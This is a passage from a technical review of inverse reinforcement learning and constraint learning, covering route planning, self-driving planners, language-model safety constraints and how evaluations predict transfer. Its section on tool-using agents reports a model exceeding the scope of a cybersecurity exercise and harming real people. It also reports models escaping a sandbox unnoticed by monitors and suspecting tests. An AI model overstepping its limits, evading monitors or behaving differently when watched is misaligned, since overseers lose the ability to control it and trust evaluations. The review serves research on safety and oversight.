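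The training set held 110 million trips recorded over two weeks. Barnes and colleagues compared the learned reward with a baseline that picks the fastest route but adds hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Their main measure was the route match rate, which Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* defines as the percentage of travelled routes that exactly match the suggested one. For driving worldwide, it rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters in the test cities, the relative gain was 24.1%. About half of all drives still differed from the suggestion at some point. Because people were navigating with the app when their trips were recorded, their routes partly reflect its suggestions.

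Maximum-entropy IRL has to add up the probabilities of all possible routes to each destination, and to repeat this whenever the reward changes. Four changes made that feasible at this scale:

- Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and trained a separate model for each.
- They merged stretches of road that have only one exit into the next stretch, and split junctions with many exits into several simpler ones. Together this made training 2.7 times faster, with almost no effect on route quality.
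- They started each calculation from the value of the best route, which saved the work of spreading information outwards from the destination. This made training 16% faster.
- Their new algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, considers all possible routes for a fixed number of turns and only the best route after that. With a horizon of ten turns, it trained 70% faster than standard maximum-entropy IRL and gave the most accurate routes.

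The final model still took 1.4 GPU-years to train.

The new algorithm reduced the compute needed for training, but most of the accuracy gain came from a larger reward model. For driving, the algorithm beat the next-best IRL method by only 0.4%. In the nine test cities, the baseline matched 42.7% of drives. A network that scored general features, such as road type and speed limit, raised this to 46.3%. Adding a separate parameter for each stretch of road, which brings the worldwide model to 360 million parameters, raised it to 50.3%. More than half of the gain therefore came from knowledge of particular roads, which doesn't help on roads without data. The regional models also lost accuracy when Barnes and colleagues tried them in other regions. For both reasons, they rejected training in a small area and using the result worldwide.

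The learned reward transfers very well to new tasks within its own region, where the same stored rewards work for trips to different destinations. A learned policy would have needed a separate set of choices for each destination.

Some individual parameters come close to being learned constraints. In Spokane, the map marked a road as drivable although flexible posts blocked it. Drivers went another way, and the model learned a large penalty for the blocked stretch. This is the same inference as in the example of the driver's unused shortcut. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a bonus that offset the map's penalty. Both are soft adjustments to the reward, while the hard limits come from the map, which gives forbidden turns a reward of minus infinity before any learning starts.

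Route choice succeeds partly because it closely resembles a gridworld. The states are discrete, and a turn always leads to the same road. Millions of demonstrations are available, and new trips provide a simple test. The true reward is unknown, but travel time is a good first approximation, and Barnes and colleagues started training from the hand-tuned baseline. A poor suggestion usually adds only a few minutes to a trip, and the driver can ignore it and still handles the traffic lights and pedestrians. DriveIRL, by contrast, had to predict what other drivers would do, and its mistakes could have caused a crash.

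### Robotaxis and trucks in 2025 and 2026

DriveIRL did not lead directly to a commercial service. According to Tech Brew (2025), Motional was still moving from rule-based to learned planning in March 2025, nearly three years after the paper. The company had restarted after a crisis in 2024 (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas*, 2026). On 2 December 2026, it began carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas with nobody at the wheel (Broderick, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, 2026). The pick-up points include the Strip, where DriveIRL had its first road test.

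Motional describes its newer learned planner as a scene encoder, a generator and a ranker, much the same division as in DriveIRL. But a ranker can learn by methods other than IRL, so the shared design does not show that the cars on Uber use IRL. The company also kept separate safety measures. In *How Motional is Accelerating Scale, Affordability and Safety with Large Driving Models*, its chief executive, Major (2025), writes that a system trained purely end to end, from sensors to driving, might get 80% to 95% of the way. Major considers that too little to remove the driver, and describes combining large learned models with "tried and true safety backstops".

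Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, gives the clearest hint that IRL is in wider use. Its *AI Transparency* lists maximum-entropy IRL among several techniques that research groups are adopting as they take up an approach Aurora has discussed using on the road for years. It does not specify which of those techniques choose the truck's actions. Aurora's *AI Alignment* describes a design in which one part proposes behaviours and another ranks them. For the rules of the road, Aurora relies on written requirements that every driver must obey, which it calls invariants, rather than on learning. It accepts that the traffic code cannot settle questions such as how quickly to slow down when another car cuts in.

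### Why the hard limits are still written by hand

There appears to be no public account of a vehicle in regular service whose hard constraints were learned from demonstrations. One possible reason is that the methods for learning constraints are not good enough. DriveIRL without its filter needed a takeover every 1.4 miles, and Tomov and colleagues note that dangerous situations are rare in recordings of human driving. But DriveIRL learned a preference, so its failures are only indirect evidence about constraint learning. A direct test would replace the hand-written filter with a learned hard constraint, keep the rest of the planner, and compare takeovers on the same roads, but none of the published road tests did this.

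Another explanation is that written rules are easier to check. An engineer can read the DriveIRL filter's few numbers, test each one and explain it to a regulator, which is much harder with a network of 88,700 parameters. GM's *Compound AI* says that end-to-end models are hard to validate because they have no clear boundaries between components, and describes adding physics and traffic rules around them as guardrails. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents a learned driver that also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads, so the system can check its safety while driving. Traffic law is already written down, so there is little reason to infer the meaning of a red light from behaviour. Constraint learning would be more useful for unwritten rules, but the companies that describe their designs treat those as preferences for a ranker.

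Companies may also be using learned constraints without publishing them. Aurora's remarks suggest that IRL is more common on the road than in the research literature. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for hard constraints, because Aurora openly says it writes its traffic rules in. The need for checkable rules is the explanation with the most direct support, although the evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in presenting their cars as easy to verify.

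## Language models and language agents

DriveIRL's safety filter can enforce a gap of 1.5 metres because the car's sensors measure the gap. Checking whether a language model obeys a rule like "do not reveal private data" is much harder, because the answer depends on what a sentence means, who reads it and the conversation so far. A phone number is harmless in a restaurant listing but can be dangerous in a reply to a stalker.

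### States made of text

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes writing as a constrained decision process. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The new state is the old text with that token added, so the dynamics are known exactly.

The number of states is the main difficulty. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible texts of just 20 tokens. Demonstrators have written almost none of them, so a text's absence from the demonstrations is little evidence that a rule forbids it. A method has to recognise when differently worded texts mean the same thing. It also can't work through a list of candidate constraints, as Scobee and Sastry's algorithm does, because any sentence could be a rule.

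The dynamics are also unknown for an agent that uses tools, because the results of actions such as running programs and sending emails depend on other software and on people.

People can avoid some of these problems by stating the rule themselves. Yang, Hu and Chow (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, built a benchmark in which an agent must earn reward while obeying rules written in free text. One part of their agent turns each rule into a representation of forbidden states, and another uses this representation to choose actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) also starts from a known rule, but uses language models to estimate the cost from the text, so nobody has to write a cost function.

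### A gridworld in words

*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes learning a reward and several safety costs from good and bad demonstrations. In one example of a bad demonstration, a chatbot names the wrong capital of France and insults the user.

Their experiment, however, takes place on a 5-by-5 grid. Each state is a sentence of the form "You are in room (x, y)", and the four actions are "go north", "go south", "go east" and "go west". The agent has to walk from one corner to the opposite one without entering a dangerous cell. After 100 rounds of training, a second dangerous cell appears.

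In the main version, the learned cost is a table with one entry for each combination of room and action, so it does not depend on the wording. The reward is given in advance. Another version fine-tunes DistilBERT, a small language model. The results table shows averages over ten trials, with violations counted per episode.

| | Safe success, one dangerous cell | Violations | Safe success, two dangerous cells | Violations |
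|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, no constraint | 16% | 1.76 | 19% | 2.59 |
| Table, learned constraint | 21% | 0.83 | 23% | 1.52 |
| Table, hand-coded constraint | 21% | 1.10 | 21% | 1.86 |
| DistilBERT, no constraint | 30% | 1.34 | 29% | 2.18 |
| DistilBERT, learned constraint | 20% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| DistilBERT, hand-coded constraint | 90% | 0.08 | 90% | 0.04 |

In the table version, the learned constraint reduced violations, but even the correct, hand-coded constraint gave a success rate of only 21%. The task is easy, since 18 of the 70 shortest routes avoid both dangerous cells. The policy training was therefore too weak for this comparison to show much about the quality of the constraints.

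The paper's abstract highlights the zero violations with DistilBERT, but an agent that never reaches the goal can easily avoid violations, like the warehouse robot that stands still. The success rate was 20%, with a standard deviation of 40%, which is exactly what ten trials would give if the agent always succeeded in two and never in the other eight. The same language model succeeded 90% of the time with the hand-coded constraint, so the learned constraint was probably too restrictive.

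The training labels may be one reason. Chua and colleagues describe counting every step of a bad demonstration as a violation, including the harmless steps before the dangerous one. They report that some harmless actions received slightly higher costs in the table version.

The experiment doesn't test whether a learned constraint transfers either. When the second dangerous cell appeared, the learner received new demonstrations generated for the new layout. This shows that the method can relearn a rule, but the agent didn't have to apply an old one in a new situation.

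### Learning from an agent's traces

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) learns from traces, which are records of an agent's steps, in a more realistic setting, but it infers a reward rather than a constraint. A language model writes candidate reward functions as short programs, and an evolutionary search improves them until they explain the expert's behaviour. *ILCL* uses a similar genetic search, but over logical formulas instead of programs.

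Sapora and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, on the instruction-following gridworld BabyAI and on AndroidWorld, where agents operate phone apps. They report highly accurate rewards and strong policies. A person can also read the resulting program and check it for mistakes, which is impossible with the weights of a neural network. But a program that recognises a finished task may not include the rules the expert obeyed along the way.

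*MetaAct* (2026) concerns executable constraints on the actions of embodied language agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. Traces of such agents can show what is impossible more easily than what is forbidden. A command to open a locked door fails, and the trace records the failure. But if a rule forbids opening an unlocked door, the command still works and nothing in the trace marks it as wrong. To learn that rule, an observer needs either a label or a demonstrator who leaves the door shut when opening it would have helped.

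### Reconstructing a model's reward

Inverse reinforcement learning can also help work out what developers trained a language model to do. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they fit a reward model to people's judgments of different answers, then train the language model to score well on it. Outsiders can see the answers but usually not the reward model.

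In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to reconstruct the reward used to train two Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. They knew the original reward because they had supplied it. A classifier scored how toxic each answer was, and less toxic answers received a higher reward.

The method treats non-toxic answers from the RLHF-trained model as demonstrations and toxic answers from the model before RLHF as worse alternatives. It then fits a reward that scores the demonstrations higher, with a heavier penalty for pairs ranked in the wrong order. The method trains only one linear layer on top of the frozen language model.

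In a small demonstration, the 70-million-parameter model completed sentences such as "The neighbour is ..." with a pleasant or an insulting adjective. The reconstructed reward had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the original, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The main experiment tested the reconstructed rewards on 500 sentences that people had labelled, half of them toxic. The rewards classified 84% correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

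These accuracy figures measure agreement with the human labels, not with the original reward model. Both reconstructions scored slightly higher than the original. This is good for anyone who wants a toxicity filter, but a faithful reconstruction would also reproduce the original's mistakes, which an auditor most needs to find.

It is also unclear how much of the accuracy came from observing behaviour. In the main experiment, the training examples came from 1,500 sentences labelled toxic or non-toxic, which stood in for perfect demonstrations. On a separate set of prompts, RLHF had reduced the smaller model's probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.7%, but the larger model's only from 23.7% to 22.2%. The larger model still gave the more accurate reward, probably because it represents language better.

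Joselowitz and colleagues also reused the reconstructed rewards to train language models. Toxicity fell to 6.2% for the smaller model and 22.3% for the larger one, about the same as with the original reward. When the original RLHF had worked poorly, the smaller model's reconstruction classified only 50% of sentences correctly, no better than guessing, and training on it raised toxicity to 16.5%. They suggest using such failures to detect poor RLHF. But the reconstruction itself could also be at fault, and someone without the original reward could not easily tell which had failed.

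### Many rewards with the same ranking

The problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour also appears in language models. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the smaller model's reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these versions separated toxic from non-toxic sentences about equally well, but they used different scales. Some gave toxic sentences large penalties, while others gave non-toxic sentences large bonuses.

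The scale of the reward matters when a developer combines it with another goal. Suppose one reconstructed reward scores a polite answer 5 points above an insulting one, and another scores it 20 points above. Both rank the answers correctly. But if the insulting answer earns 10 extra points for being more useful, a model trained on the first reward gives the insulting answer, while a model trained on the second gives the polite one. A frozen reward correction has the same weakness when the value of a shortcut rises.

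Joselowitz and colleagues see the variety as a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. But the developer has to know already which scale is right, because the demonstrations do not determine it. The 60 versions come from successive stages of one training run, so separate runs might differ even more.

### Labels in place of demonstrations

Other methods learn a safety cost from people's judgments of text. Chua and colleagues describe an early example, Safe RLHF (2023), which trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a learned measure of harm below a threshold. The reward for helpfulness also comes from human feedback.

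In the station example, learning from judgments would mean asking people whether drivers may cross the solid line, while inferring constraints from behaviour means watching a driver who never does. By asking, an observer can also learn about the farm tracks, which the driver's behaviour left open. But the answers show what people call acceptable, which may differ from what they do, and they leave out any rule that nobody thought to ask about.

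Chen and colleagues adapted an idea for learning constraints from demonstrations, but their version needs text labeled as safe or unsafe. The idea came from Lindner and colleagues, who treat mixtures of demonstrated policies as safe. These mixtures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and the time their algorithm takes to find the sides grows with $N^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ for $N$ examples and $d$ features. Two of the language models that Chen and colleagues studied use 4,096 features, which makes the exponent 2,048, so they trained a classifier to place the sides instead.

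Their method, Safety Polytope (SaP), uses the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer of the network produces as it processes text. A small extra network turns the hidden state into features $f$. The text counts as safe if

$$\varphi_k^{\top}f\le\xi_k\qquad\text{for every side }k=1,\dots,K .$$

Each $\varphi_k$ sets the direction of one side of the polytope, and $\xi_k$ sets its position. SaP checks the model's hidden state before each new token. If the state is outside the polytope, SaP looks for the smallest change that would bring it back inside, and the model continues from the changed state.

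### Attacks that were not in the training data

Chen and colleagues tested SaP against attacks, which are ways of phrasing a harmful request so that the model complies. Some attacks add strings found by a search program, while people write others by hand. For each language model, the team trained SaP on the three most successful attack methods, then tested it on those three and six others.

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks with SaP | Highest possible average for the six new methods |
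|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% | 17.7% |

The last column is calculated from the published averages. It assumes that every attack that still succeeded used a method absent from training, so the true figures can be no higher. For Llama2 and Ministral, the learned constraint clearly works against new attack methods. SaP also left the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, almost unchanged.

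The test has two limits. Chen and colleagues trained SaP on the most effective attacks, reserving only one stronger method, Adaptive Attack, for testing, so the other new methods were weaker than those SaP had already seen. They also held back methods of attack instead of types of harm, so the results do not show whether SaP would recognise a type of harm missing from its training data.

Under many attacks, SaP made Ministral's output incoherent, which may partly explain the low attack success rate. Incoherent answers are useless to attackers, but they would also be useless to ordinary users if SaP intervened by mistake.

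Accuracy on labelled text was a poor guide to how well a defence worked. An ordinary neural network classified test examples more accurately than the polytope for all three language models (97% against 91% on Llama2), but it gave much weaker protection when Chen and colleagues used it to steer the model in the same way. Steering may move the hidden state to a point unlike any training example, so the shape of the boundary matters as well as which side each example falls on.

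A polytope is also tied to the language model it came from, much as a backward reachable tube is tied to one robot's dynamics. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) describes SaP as learning its boundaries over frozen hidden states, which are specific to each model. Qwen2 represents text with 1,536 numbers and Llama2 with 4,096, so one model's polytope cannot be applied to the other without some translation. Ministral also uses 4,096 numbers, but they do not mean the same things as Llama2's.

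### Rules written as sentences

A rule in plain language avoids that problem, because any language model can read it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, infer such rules from pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. The name refers to Constitutional AI, which starts with a list of written principles, called a constitution, and uses it to judge answers. The inverse problem is to find the constitution $c$ that best explains existing judgments:

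$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_{\text{original}},\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n .$$

Here $p_M(c)$ stands for the choices a language model $M$ makes when it follows the constitution. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the model makes the original choice. The maximum number of principles is $n$.

The algorithm works in five steps:

1. A language model looks at each pair and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
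2. A clustering program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The algorithm keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to all the pairs, and the algorithm counts how often it gives the right choice, the wrong choice or no answer.
5. The algorithm discards principles that do not help or that rarely apply, then keeps the best of the rest.

To check the method against known rules, Findeis and colleagues made small datasets, each with 30 pairs generated from three principles. In one dataset, the principles were to prefer cats to dogs, green to blue and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The constitutions often came close to the true principles, and they improved agreement when the principles differed from the language model's own preferences.

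They also learned a constitution from 65 pairs of answers with human judgments and tested it on another 65. To see whether the method could learn unusual preferences, they reversed all the judgments. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed judgments 27% of the time without a constitution and 66% of the time with one, but reversing the choices it made without a constitution would have given 73%. With 324 pairs for learning, agreement was 61%, so extra data did not help.

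GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions. Anthropic's Claude models followed the best constitution better than GPT-3.5-Turbo but less well than GPT-4o. So a written rule can be reused with another model, but its effect depends on how well that model follows it. These results come from unseen pairs in the same dataset, which are a weaker test than a new kind of request.

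The method is also better suited to common preferences than to rare prohibitions. By default, it discards any principle relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. A rule against giving out people's home addresses might matter in one conversation in a thousand, so the algorithm would drop it even if every judgment were consistent with it. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm misses constraints on rarely visited states for much the same reason. Findeis and colleagues also point out that different constitutions can explain the same judgments, so a constitution that explains them well may not contain people's actual reasons.

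### Violations by agents with tools

Some of the most detailed evidence of tool-using agents breaking rules comes from an accident during a cybersecurity exercise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses for its general release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

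That is 21% of runs, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The figure comes from one exercise without the usual safeguards, so it is not an estimate of how often the model breaks rules in ordinary use.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why this happened. The model often used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

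A model can therefore state the relevant facts correctly and still break the rule, so learning the right constraint solves only part of the problem. In the simulated peg task, too, many policies disobeyed a fairly accurate formula. Agent traces are also risky to use as demonstrations. Given all 43 runs, for example, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm could never learn the rule against leaving the exercise.

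A count of violations is also incomplete if agents can hide them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is about monitors, programs that review an agent's actions or written reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes a test in which AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can do. The monitor reviewed only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

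The 45% rate of undetected escapes excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI had asked the model to escape, so the test measures how many violations a monitor could miss, not how often the model would try to escape on its own. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

### When a model suspects a test

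Even a perfect monitor can only record how an agent behaves during the test. According to 凤凰网, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one AISI test. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the AISI findings, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

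Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs when it suspects it is being tested and in 20% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the measured violation rate is about 1.8%. In ordinary use, where it has no such suspicion, the rate would be 20%. Looking only at the test runs where the agent suspects nothing would not help much, because a test of 100 runs would include about four of them, and there is a 41% chance that none of those four would contain a violation.

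The real size of the effect is unknown. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a different measure, based on signs inside the model that suspicion of a test influenced a choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the model's behaviour changed as a result, or even in which direction.

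It is unclear whether suspecting a test makes a model behave better or worse. The model might behave better because it expects somebody to be watching. In the cybersecurity exercise, however, the belief that the targets were simulated served as a reason to attack them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such violations as important evidence even if the model thought nobody would be hurt, since the people in the original incident were real.

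A language agent's suspicion that it is being tested could distort the constraints learned from its behavior, as well as measurements of that behavior. An agent that reads its instructions and surroundings closely is harder to observe unnoticed than a driver filmed by a drone. If the agent obeys a rule only when it suspects a test, traces collected in a test environment will make it seem to obey the rule all the time.

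## Which evaluation practices predicted transfer

A language agent that infers it is being tested may behave differently once the test is over. Robots and driving planners don't make this inference, but their test scores can be just as poor a guide to later behaviour. To find out how informative a test is, researchers score the same policies in the test and in a harder setting, then compare the scores.

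No published study appears to have tested which evaluation practices predict transfer in constraint learning. The evidence comes from imitation learning, reward learning, driving planners and robot control, so any lessons for constraint learning are inferred from those fields.

Most of these studies report a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. The Pearson correlation $r$ is 1 when the two sets of scores rise together along a straight line. The Spearman correlation $\rho$ is 1 when both sets rank the policies in the same order. For both, zero means no relation.

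### Scores in the training environment and in changed ones

Liu and colleagues scored policies in the same environments where the methods had learned, and later papers such as Subramanian and colleagues' do the same. In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) measured how well such a score predicts performance in changed environments. In their eight tasks, a small simulated robot moves around a square workspace, usually pushing coloured blocks. The methods learned each task from ten human demonstrations, all with the same starting layout. Toyer and colleagues then scored the policies in that layout and in variants that each changed one aspect of it. A policy scores 0 for doing nothing and 1 for matching a perfect demonstrator.

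The table shows two methods, behavioural cloning and GAIL. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's action in each situation. GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's, using a training loop much like the one in constraint learning. The last row is calculated from the published averages for ten versions of these methods.

| | Original layout | Objects moved slightly | New shapes | New colours | New layout |
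|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Correlation with original score | | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.17 |

The original score predicted performance well after small changes, but hardly at all in a new layout. In one task, the robot always drove along a similar arc, wherever it started. The correlation for new layouts was low partly because no version scored above 0.22 in them, which left little difference between versions to predict.

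Changing the environment tests transfer only if the change pushes the policy into states that were rare in the training data. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this in RecSim, a simulated recommendation system, by gradually reducing the supply of each task's preferred genre. Without any change, an older IRL method called IQ-Learn was competitive with the paper's own method. But IQ-Learn lost 17 percentage points of its return for every additional 10% of time in unfamiliar states, while the paper's method had no measurable loss. Plausible changes to the dynamics of a four-room gridworld and a highway simulator did not produce a comparable shift in the states visited, so a study that tested only those changes could easily have concluded that IQ-Learn transfers well.

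### Retraining from scratch

The training loop produces a policy and a learned function together, and most papers evaluate the function by how well that policy performs. A stricter test freezes the function and uses it to train a new policy from scratch.

Gleave and colleagues (*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, 2020) ran both tests on two versions of AIRL, an IRL method, in a simulated maze where the agent has to go around a wall. The policies trained alongside the learned rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about the same as a policy trained on the true reward (−5.2). New policies trained on the frozen rewards scored −27 and −31, although neither the maze nor the task had changed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were reasonable where the original policies went but wrong in places a new policy visits while learning.

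The two tests can even give opposite results. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards for Half-Cheetah from simulated preferences between short clips of its behaviour. They trained the original policy for different lengths of time, up to eight million steps. For each length, they repeated the reward learning ten times and trained five new policies from scratch each time. Longer training raised the original policy's true reward but lowered that of the new policies. Their explanation is that a well-trained policy produces mostly clips of good running, so the reward network learns little about the bad running that every new policy starts with.

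In a second experiment, the agent had to stay inside one of two connected rooms. With a single reward network, some retrained policies did much better than the original and almost as many did much worse. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every retrained policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies' scores hardly changed, so the usual practice of scoring only those policies would not have revealed the improvement. The effect of longer training did not appear in their small tabular environments, so a gridworld may be a poor place to look for it.

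The length of retraining also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes rewards that produced near-optimal new policies in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic management. But in the glucose task, the new policy got worse when it was trained for much longer than the policy used during reward learning.

A learned constraint may have the same weakness. The loop forbids a shortcut while the policy is taking it, but once the policy stops, the network receives no further examples of the shortcut and may gradually come to allow it again. Gaurav and colleagues' method should be less exposed to this, because it raises the cost of all earlier policies at every round. Anwar and colleagues' re-use experiments were retraining tests of this kind, and they exposed a fault in the penalty baseline that was not apparent from its score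 on the original robot.

### Distances between reward functions

Retraining takes a lot of computing time, and a poor result can mean that the training failed rather than that the learned reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed comparing a learned reward directly with the true one, using a measure called EPIC. It first replaces each reward $R(s,a,s')$, for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$, with

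$$R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are randomly drawn states and actions. These averages cancel potential shaping, such as a bonus for entering a tunnel that a penalty for leaving it takes back. EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation $r$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of moves, and converts it to a distance:

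$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale or shaping, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Comparing reward functions directly can reveal differences that a policy test misses. In a 3-by-3 gridworld, two reward functions lead to the same route when every move succeeds, but one has a large penalty beside the route. On a slippery floor, the best policy under that reward takes a detour. A policy test on a dry floor would not reveal this difference, but the EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.27.

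In the maze experiment, the distance predicted how well new policies would do, including in a second maze with the wall in a different place. The distances below use a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

| Reward function | Distance from true reward | Score, original maze | Score, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
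| Learned from preferences | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function, Mirage, to make their own distance measure fail. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one remote spot, where the reward is higher than at the real goal. Measured on expert behaviour alone, its distance from the true reward was 0.00005, because the expert never goes near the spot. Measured on random behaviour, the distance was 0.017, smaller than for any of the learned rewards. Yet a policy trained on Mirage failed in both mazes.

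A reward with a small error on its training data can still produce a bad policy when it is optimised, and Mirage is an extreme case. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a test set can only show that a reward is accurate on that set's distribution, and that optimising the reward changes the distribution. Optimisation favours whatever behaviour scores highest, so it will find a rare error if that error inflates the reward enough.

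STARC is a family of distances between reward functions that also takes the environment's dynamics into account. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and that a small distance limits the worst-case regret, meaning the true reward lost by optimising the wrong function. They also compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, and a comparable STARC distance had 0.856. Changing how EPIC measures the size of a reward lowered its correlation to 0.052.

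Neither measure can be applied directly to constraints, because both ignore differences that matter when a cost has a limit. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but doubling every cost can push a permitted route over the limit. EPIC also ignores a constant added to every step, but Anwar and colleagues' penalty baseline failed because it gave every permitted step a cost of 0.5. A distance for constraints would have to count these differences, and computing it would require the true constraint.

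### Accuracy on labelled text

For language models, the quickest check of a reward model is its accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. Accuracy is measured on a test set, so Skalse and colleagues' objection applies. McKinney and colleagues cite a study by Bai and others in which a reward model predicted people's choices less well for answers that it scored highly, which are the answers that training encourages.

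Chen and colleagues ran the experiment closest to constraint learning. Their safety polytope protected language models better than a more accurate classifier did, but they tested only three models, too few to estimate a correlation.

### Open-loop and closed-loop driving scores

In driving research, an open-loop test compares the planner's proposed path with what the human driver did, while a closed-loop test lets the planner drive, so its actions affect what happens next. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the closed-loop scores reported here are for traffic that reacts to the planner's car.

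| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with learned adjustment | 84 | 92 |

Over the first six planners, the correlation is −0.92, so anyone choosing by open-loop score would have picked one of the worst drivers. PDM-Open predicts the human's path well, but when it drives, its small errors add up until it leaves the road. The hybrid planner takes PDM-Closed's path and adjusts only the part more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car's controller never uses. This adjustment doubled the open-loop score without changing the driving.

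Closed-loop simulation has faults of its own. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage because a similar model controls the surrounding traffic. In Dauner and colleagues' results, IDM scored about the same with replayed traffic (76), so the advantage was probably small there. In the same results, the human drivers' recorded paths scored 94 with replayed traffic but only 80 with reacting traffic, so simulated drivers who react are not necessarily realistic.

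Newer open-loop tests check for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, instead of measuring distance from the human's path. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for planners scored on both NAVSIM, an open-loop test of this kind, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90 across eight planners. For distance from the human's path, they report a correlation with Bench2Drive scores of −0.36 across seven planners, though the values in their table give −0.14. Neither negative value is distinguishable from chance. With only eight planners, the NAVSIM result is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98.

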